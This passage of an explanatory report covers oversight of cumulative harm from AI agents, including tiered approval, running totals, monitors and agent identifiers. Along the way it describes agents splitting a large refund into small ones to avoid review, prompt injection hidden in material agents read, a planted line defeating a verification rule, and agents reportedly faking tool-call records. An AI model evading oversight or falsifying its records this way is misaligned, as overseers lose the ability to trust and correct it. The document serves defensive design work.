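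Each chemical's share is its exposure divided by the level considered safe for that chemical. If the chemicals act as a combined dose, as in the yeast experiment, the shares should add up to no more than 1. Eight chemicals, each at its own limit, add up to 8. A factor of 10 caps each share at 0.1, so the eight add up to at most 0.8.

| Chemicals present, each at its limit | Total without a factor | Total with a factor of 10 |
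| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 3 |

A factor of 10 is five times stricter than necessary for two chemicals, but allows three times the safe amount for thirty. Whoever chooses the factor is guessing how many chemicals will occur together and how close each will be to its limit. Like arXiv's limit of two papers a month, the factor restricts each contributor but not the number of contributors.

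Companies could apply the factor without knowing anything about one another's products, which is a great advantage over a running total. But it would be expensive for companies whose chemicals were already close to the limit. According to *Too little, too late* by the EEB, a network of environmental groups, the Commission was considering applying the factor only to chemicals produced in high volumes. That would probably have covered many of the largest exposures but left out many small ones.

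None of this has become law. A revision of REACH had been planned since 2020, and the Commission's internal review board rejected a first version in September 2025. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that Commissioner Roswall told the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the proposal would not go ahead. pinfa, an association of flame-retardant makers, concluded that the mixture factor was among the ideas abandoned or postponed. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* notes that the German chemical industry welcomed the decision to leave REACH unchanged.

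The mixture factor could still return. The Commission plans to use a committee procedure to change REACH's annexes, one of which contains the rules for safety assessments. In February 2026 it also gave its scientific committee on health and environmental risks a mandate to revise the committee's work on mixtures (European Commission, *SCHEER*, 2026). No evidence from practice yet shows whether a mixture factor protects anyone.

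### Which features help, and which harms remain

None of these rules has a well-measured record of success. The closest thing to a comparison is the morning at Knight, when seven servers filled their orders and stopped while the eighth, which had no working counter, kept going. The eighth server also ran different software, but the missing counter let the trades continue. A ceiling is most useful when software checks the total before each action and can refuse the next one. When a ceiling only produces a report, as with cash, its value depends on whether someone has time to read the report.

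The ceiling also needs to be a definite number that somebody reviews periodically. The cash threshold is clear but fifty years out of date. The wetland permits expire every five years, so the Corps has to review them, but its engineers have little to measure the total against because the limit is defined only as "minimal".

Totals are easiest to keep when one organisation takes all the actions or sees all the transactions, as a retailer does with its refunds. The Corps adds up the actions of unrelated developers, which is closer to what crowding requires, but it can do so because they need its permission. Even so, it has chosen not to require notice of every project.

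All four approaches would miss harms such as the refund agent's twenty wrong refunds a day, because none of their totals separates wrong refunds from right ones.

The thousand code contributions pose a different problem, because no agency licenses contributions to volunteer projects and no agent's owner sees the full queue. A mixture factor needs no shared record, but it would not work here because a code contribution, unlike a chemical release, cannot usefully be reduced to a fraction of its size. If the volunteers have 30 hours a week for review, an equal share for each of the thousand owners is 1.8 minutes, and reviewing one contribution takes ten minutes.

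These totals would also miss a harm that comes from an unusual combination of actions. The two agents that can leak customer records together might need only one email to do it, so both would stay far below any limit on files read or emails sent.

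## Designing oversight that catches cumulative harm from agents

An overseer needs both running totals and rules about combinations, because totals alone would miss the two agents that leak customer records, and combination rules alone would miss the twenty wrong refunds a day. Bahidika's algorithm against tier laundering uses both, so it is a natural starting point, although a deployer would have to close several gaps in it.

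### Bahidika's algorithm

Each time an agent proposes an action, the algorithm assigns it a tier. The algorithm keeps a list of recent actions and session counters for money, changes, actions visible to outsiders and reads of sensitive files. It also has templates of known harmful patterns. One template might describe an agent that reads a password file and then makes 25 small uploads. Each step would be in Tier 1 or 2, but together they amount to data theft.

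The action gets the highest of three tiers:

effective tier = max(the action's own tier, the tier of any matching template, the counter tier)

The counter tier is 3, which requires a person's approval, if any counter is over its threshold. Otherwise it is 1.

Suppose the retailer puts small refunds in Tier 1 and sets the money threshold at $150. When the agent starts on its forty refunds for the office chairs, the first three go through and bring the counter to $150. The fourth would bring it to $200, so the algorithm sends that refund to a person, who can look at the whole $2,000 request.

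Taking a maximum works here because one of the inputs is calculated from a total. By contrast, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it, so it rates a system of two low-risk agents as low-risk even if together they can leak customer records.

The counters cover only a single session. If the customer came back in fourteen chats and got no more than $150 in each, the agent could pay out the full $2,000 without review. The twenty wrong refunds a day would also escape review.

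The templates cover only patterns that somebody has already thought of. *Sapien* (2026) instead uses policies that describe the permitted sequences of tool calls, and a call goes through only if it continues one of them. This would block unforeseen combinations by default, whether harmful or useful, so the approach suits routine work better than open-ended tasks.

In practice, the sketch also requires too many approvals. Once a counter exceeds its threshold, it stays there, so every later action in the session needs approval, even looking up an order. The deployer could avoid this by requiring approval only for actions that add to that counter. The deployer should also subtract refused refunds from the total, because the algorithm counts an action before anyone has approved it.

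Bahidika did not test the algorithm and calls testing it a priority for the field. Nobody appears to have published such a test since May 2026, but researchers have tested systems with similar parts.

### A tested system of running totals

An action budget is simpler than the algorithm because it needs only a total and a limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, describes budgets for tool calls, text processed, time and risk. These budgets set a fixed point at which the agent must stop, ask a person or undo its work. The survey's description doesn't specify how high each budget should be.

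Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested one answer in *RATION*. Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits in it, such as "send at most three emails". It also matches the task to a category of similar past tasks. The system then sets ceilings on total tool calls, on calls that change something or contact an outsider, and on the amount of text processed. Each ceiling is the level that 95% of harmless past runs in that category stayed within.

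During the task, ordinary software checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool outside the permitted list. If a call would exceed a ceiling based on past runs, the software holds it, asks the agent to reconsider and raises that ceiling by half.

The researchers added these controls one at a time and tried to hijack the agents with instructions hidden in the material they read:

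| Controls in use | Successful attacks, AgentDyn tasks | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, telecom tasks | Harmless tasks completed, telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% | 42.3% | 75.5% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 65.0% | 17.2% | 71.8% |
| The above and user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 65.0% | 14.7% | 71.8% |
| The above and a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 70.0% | 6.4% | 70.0% |
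| The above and ceilings from past runs | 1.4% | 63.3% | 6.4% | 72.7% |

Limits on totals blocked attacks that limits on single actions had let through, especially on AgentDyn. The ceilings from past runs helped only on AgentDyn. When the researchers added those ceilings, completion of harmless AgentDyn tasks fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the drop may be due to chance.

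Totals can also help when there is no attacker. In one scenario, a missing web page led agents to probe addresses nobody had asked them to visit. This happened in 83.3% of runs without protection and in none with the full system.

This is good evidence that software can enforce totals during a task and leave most legitimate work alone. It is much weaker evidence about harm that builds slowly. A hijacked agent tends to take extra actions, which a count can detect, but an agent that misreads a refund instruction takes no more actions than usual. The system's totals also cover only one task. And because the ceiling rises by half at every hold, it works more like a series of reminders than a cap. A ceiling of 20 calls would pass 1,100 after ten holds.

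If the budget counts all activity, harmless work also uses it up. Suppose the refund agent's 400 daily refunds average $40, or $16,000 in all, and 5% are wrong. A daily budget of $5,000 would stop the agent less than a third of the way through the day, even though about 95% of the money it had paid by then went to valid refunds. The deployer would soon raise the budget until it caught nothing.

### Choosing what to count

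A deployer can avoid much of this by counting harm to a receptor, as assessors did with the trout river. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. A count of tool calls might eventually catch this, but minutes offline would be a better unit because the receptor is the people who need the service.

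Overseers sometimes need to measure the combined result of an agent's actions rather than count them. CFA Institute describes an investment portfolio that slowly becomes too concentrated even though no single trade breaches a limit. Counting trades would do little to detect this, so after each trade the overseer has to measure how much of the portfolio depends on one company or industry.

Tracking one receptor may not be enough, either. If the retailer tracks only its own losses, an agent that refuses valid refunds will look like an improvement. The retailer also needs to count the customers who were owed money and did not get it.

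Some harms, such as loss of trust or confidentiality, have no good unit of measurement. An overseer can still write rules about them, for example that an agent must not send a customer's file outside the company without approval for that file. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules of this kind on recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection, but also 29.3% of its harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

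Most of these false alarms came from poor records. The logs rarely included approvals, so a rule against unapproved transfers flagged every transfer. They never included times, so no rule could limit how many actions an agent took in six hours. A deployer that wants to enforce such rules should first record who approved each action, when it happened, whom it affected and how much was involved.

The system that carries out an action, not the agent, should write the record, because an agent or an attacker may falsify it. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where a payee's details came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version in 94–99% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The rule worked again once it checked which lookup had actually produced the details.

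According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents learned to fake their tool calls during an attack on Hugging Face, so the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. The retailer should therefore take its refund totals from the payment system. For other actions, *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the computer's operating system, beneath the tools an agent reports using. Its test includes 18 rules that span several events.

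### Which actions belong together

The court cases suggest two questions for deciding which actions to join. Would the agent have taken this step without the others? Do the steps burden the same receptor? The answers lead to different treatment:

| Would the agent have taken the step anyway? | Same receptor? | What the deployer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes or no | Treats the steps as one action and gives it the tier of the whole | Forty refunds for one set of chairs |
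| Yes | Yes | Adds the steps to one running total | Twenty wrong refunds to twenty customers |
| Yes | No | Leaves them separate | A refund and a calendar entry |

Someone has to judge the forty refunds as a single $2,000 payment, whether or not the retailer has reached a ceiling. The twenty wrong refunds should be judged only by their total.

Software can't directly observe what an agent would otherwise have done, but it can look for signs that steps are connected. The steps may answer the same request, or one may use a file that an earlier step produced, which the Cumulative Consent Ledger can trace. Another strong sign is a run of small actions just after the system has refused a large one of the same kind, as with the office chairs.

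The deployer also needs records that connect the actions. Fortune (2026) describes a task reference that would link scattered records to one job as an agent moves between companies. That would help with the steps of a single purchase, but the retailer needs a customer number to connect fourteen refund chats over a month.

A company that runs several agents should also total actions across all of them. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each member is safe alone.

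Agents that do different tasks for different customers can still share a fault. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the example of a fleet of coding agents built on one model. A bad update affects them all at once, so running more agents does not average out the error. If the retailer has ten refund agents on the same model, it should total their errors by model version, because a small rise on each of ten separate dashboards could pass for ordinary variation.

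Linking records this way could easily become surveillance of customers. Fortune addresses this by making the task reference short-lived and visible only to the companies involved. That protects people well, but calculating a thirty-day total requires a link that lasts thirty days. A reasonable compromise is to keep less information for longer. To limit refunds, the retailer needs only a customer number, dates and amounts, and it can delete the conversations much sooner.

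### Windows and their edges

Limits over short time windows catch runaway agents, but catching slow harm takes longer windows. If a fault made the refund agent pay out $50 every second, it would lose $180,000 in an hour. With a ceiling of $4,000 an hour, the payment system would stop it after 80 seconds. The same ceiling would not catch $1,000 of wrong refunds spread over a day.

Totals that reset on a fixed date can miss harm that falls on both sides of the reset. If each customer's total returns to zero on the first of the month, an agent can refund a customer $150 on 31 January and another $150 the next day. A rolling window, which always covers the previous thirty days, counts both refunds together. A customer could still collect $150 every thirty days, or about $1,800 a year, so the retailer also needs a yearly total.

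*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) bases its alarm on a score that starts at 1 and is updated over the agent's whole run. Roughly, each step multiplies the score by more than 1 if the measured risk is above the target and by less than 1 if it is below. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of a false alarm that the deployer will accept. With δ at 1%, the alarm level is 100. As long as the risk stays acceptable, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the agent runs and however often someone checks.

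The guarantee depends on measuring the risk of each step properly, which is hard for many harms. A long quiet period can also push the score close to zero, so a later problem would take longer to set off the alarm. CUSUM avoids that delay, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. A deployer could reasonably use both.

### Ceilings and the people who answer the alarms

A ceiling should reflect how much the receptor can bear, such as the hours that volunteers have for review. If nobody knows that limit, past behaviour is a rough starting point. But if a ceiling is set at the 95th percentile of past behaviour, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed it. With three such ceilings, the share that exceeds at least one could be 5% to 15%, which is 50 to 150 false alarms a day at 1,000 tasks a day.

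In the RATION tests, these alarms didn't interrupt anyone because the software sent the action back to the agent. Du and colleagues expect commercial systems to ask the user instead, and suggest using the 99th percentile as one way to reduce interruptions. That would lower the number to between 10 and 30 a day, but would miss some harm.

Even a good alarm produces many false alerts when failures are rare. *CURA* (2026) adds up risk over a computer-using agent's run. It detected 42.3% of failed runs, with a median of 31 steps left, and flagged 6.6% of successful ones. If 50 of 1,000 tasks were going to fail, an alarm with those rates would catch about 21 of them and interrupt about 63 tasks that would have succeeded, so three in four alerts would be false.

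Reducing false alarms too far can stop a monitor from raising any alerts. When *PrefixGuard* (2026) set its alarm level to allow false alarms in about 10% of successful runs, 25 of its 48 tests produced no alerts. The monitor could not separate bad runs from good ones finely enough, so any alarm level within that limit flagged neither. After each adjustment, a deployer should check that the monitor still catches known failures, because a lack of alerts does not show that nothing went wrong.

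The response to reaching the ceiling should depend on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. When losses mount by the second, software should refuse further payments immediately, because people can be too slow to react, as Knight's staff were. A customer's fourth refund can wait for a person to review it. Slow harms call for a change to the rules, because approving or refusing the one action that reached the ceiling would do little about the others.

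The number of alerts sent to reviewers needs a separate limit. If the retailer's staff can properly consider thirty alerts a day, the agent should slow down at the thirty-first. Bahidika warns that people tend to approve a request by reflex if it comes at a bad moment with too little context. The alert should therefore show the customer's total and the earlier refunds, and make refusing as easy as approving.

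### Auditing the lowest tier

Totals catch only the harms that the deployer knew to count. The audit of Tier 1 actions that Bahidika already requires could find the others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that sorting rules may send dangerous activity to weaker monitors by mistake. It adds that AI developers do not disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor.

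Auditors can estimate an agent's error rate by checking a random sample of individual actions. If they check 300 actions and find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could still make up to ten serious errors daily, so a clean sample shouldn't end the audits.

The auditor should also review some whole groups of actions, such as everything an agent did for ten customers or every change to one file since a person last approved it, because reviewing actions one at a time doesn't show how they fit together. Group reviews take more time per action, but they are the part of the audit most likely to find a combination that no template describes.

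The deployer should then act on the results, for example by moving one type of refund to Tier 3, lowering a limit or adding a template. It should also move actions to a lower tier when the extra review finds nothing, or the reviewers' workload will keep growing. Bahidika also recommends testing the boundaries before release by trying to chain Tier 1 actions into a Tier 3 outcome. A retailer that had tried this with a $2,000 refund would probably have found the gap in an afternoon.

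### The refund agent under this design

The retailer can keep all the totals itself:

| What the retailer adds up | Window | Ceiling | What happens at the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All refunds | 1 hour | $4,000 | The payment system refuses more |
| Refunds to one customer | 30 days | $200 | A person reviews the refund |
| Refunds to one customer | 1 year | $600 | A person reviews the refund |
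| Estimated wrong refunds, by model version | 1 year | $10,000 | The retailer looks for the cause and lowers the $50 limit |

The thirty-day total catches the office-chair refunds at the fourth one, even if the agent makes them in separate chats, because the total is kept per customer. Some honest customers who return several things will also reach the ceiling. If one refund in a hundred reaches it, that means four reviews a day, or about eight minutes of work.

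An auditor looks for the twenty wrong refunds a day by checking 40 of the day's 400 refunds at random, which takes 80 minutes. On average the auditor finds two wrong ones, which implies about 20 in total and a loss of up to $1,000 a day. At that rate, the estimated cumulative loss reaches the $10,000 ceiling after about ten days.

The estimate is rough. After ten days the auditor has checked 400 refunds and found about 20 wrong ones, so the true error rate probably lies between 3% and 7%. If the auditor recognises only half the wrong refunds, the estimate will be half what it should be and the ceiling will take twice as long to reach. But 20 examples of the same mistake would probably be enough to identify the misread instruction, and someone might well spot it in the first week.

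All the numbers in the table are invented, and a real retailer would have to adjust them. The arrangement needs no new technology or outside help. The hardest part is probably giving one person the job of looking at the totals, because each team may assume another team is doing it.

### The volunteer project

For the thousand code contributions, the project has to track the total. Its volunteers have 30 hours a week, enough to review 180 contributions at ten minutes each. If the project takes 180 submissions a week and then closes until the next week, its reviewers won't be overloaded, and it doesn't need to know who sent them.

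The limit burdens contributors. If all thousand contributions arrive in one week, the project turns away 820 of them, including some good ones. A weekly limit also encourages a rush of submissions when it resets. The project has to ration the places, for example by reserving some for newcomers or for fixes to problems users have reported.

Asking owners to restrain their agents is unlikely to work. Reid and colleagues point to simulations in which agents shared a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. An owner who restrains their agents also mostly leaves more for owners who don't.

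Reid and colleagues recommend quotas, prices or rationing that the shared system enforces, along with automatic pauses when total use gets too high. They would keep the trigger for a pause secret so that agents can't game it. The volunteer project could compromise by publishing whether it is open, which owners need to know, but not how close it is to closing.

A limit per account would help only if accounts corresponded to people. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, which had over 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners whom investigators could identify. On those figures, the average owner had about 88 agents and could make about 88 contributions under a limit of one per agent.

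### What agent identifiers can do

Researchers have proposed identifiers for agents since at least 2024. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that an identifier could show whether an agent was involved in an interaction and link its actions to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session.

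A session identifier is useful for investigating an incident, but a running total of harm needs a more permanent identifier, because an agent that gets a new identifier each session also gets a clean record. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose binding an agent to a person or company that is answerable for it, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when, for example, a court needed it.

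An identifier linking an agent to its owner would help most when one owner causes the whole burden. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company running the service can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it. With an identifier, it could contact the owner, who would presumably want to fix the fault.

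Identifiers would help much less if a thousand owners each sent one contribution, because the project would still have 167 hours of review to do even if it knew every owner's name. They would still let the project share out the 180 places fairly, by limiting each owner instead of each account.

Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers work only if others recognise them. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because nobody keeps a list of everyone who might rely on it.

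The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a service that issues the certificates behind secure websites. It became nearly universal because it was free and automatic. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the task.

### Keeping a total across companies

The volunteers who run a project still can't see how its contributors behave elsewhere. An agent that sends one contribution to each of 500 projects seems modest to the volunteers at each one, though it takes up 83 hours of their time in total. The platform that hosts the projects could see all 500 contributions. It could total the contributions from each owner's agents, estimate the hours of review they require, and slow down contributions from any owner who exceeds a limit.

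Many harms occur where no single platform oversees all the agents. Reid and colleagues observe that in fully open settings, nobody is in a position to monitor the whole population of agents. Companies would then have to share what they know with each other.

Bahidika wants standard incident reports like those used in aviation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* also calls for shared reporting, along with standard identifiers, continuous monitoring, and liability and insurance rules that reward good behaviour. Incident reports would still miss most crowding, because it seldom produces an incident. The foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* makes the related point that diffuse harms require monitoring above the level of the single agent.

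As well as reporting incidents, companies could report how many contributions, emails or bookings their agents sent to outsiders each month, grouped by kind of recipient. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed similar summary statistics to inform governments and the public. Totals reveal much less about individuals than linked records do, which partly answers the surveillance objection. They would be too slow to stop a sudden surge, but they could show that a burden was growing in time to act.

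Someone then has to add up the reports and have the power to act on them. If participation is voluntary, the companies that contribute most to the total have the least reason to take part. Queensland's groundwater scheme suggests starting with one receptor, one unit of measurement and an industry that can pay. For agents, the easiest place to start is probably a code-hosting platform that counts hours of review, because it already has the records and can enforce a limit.
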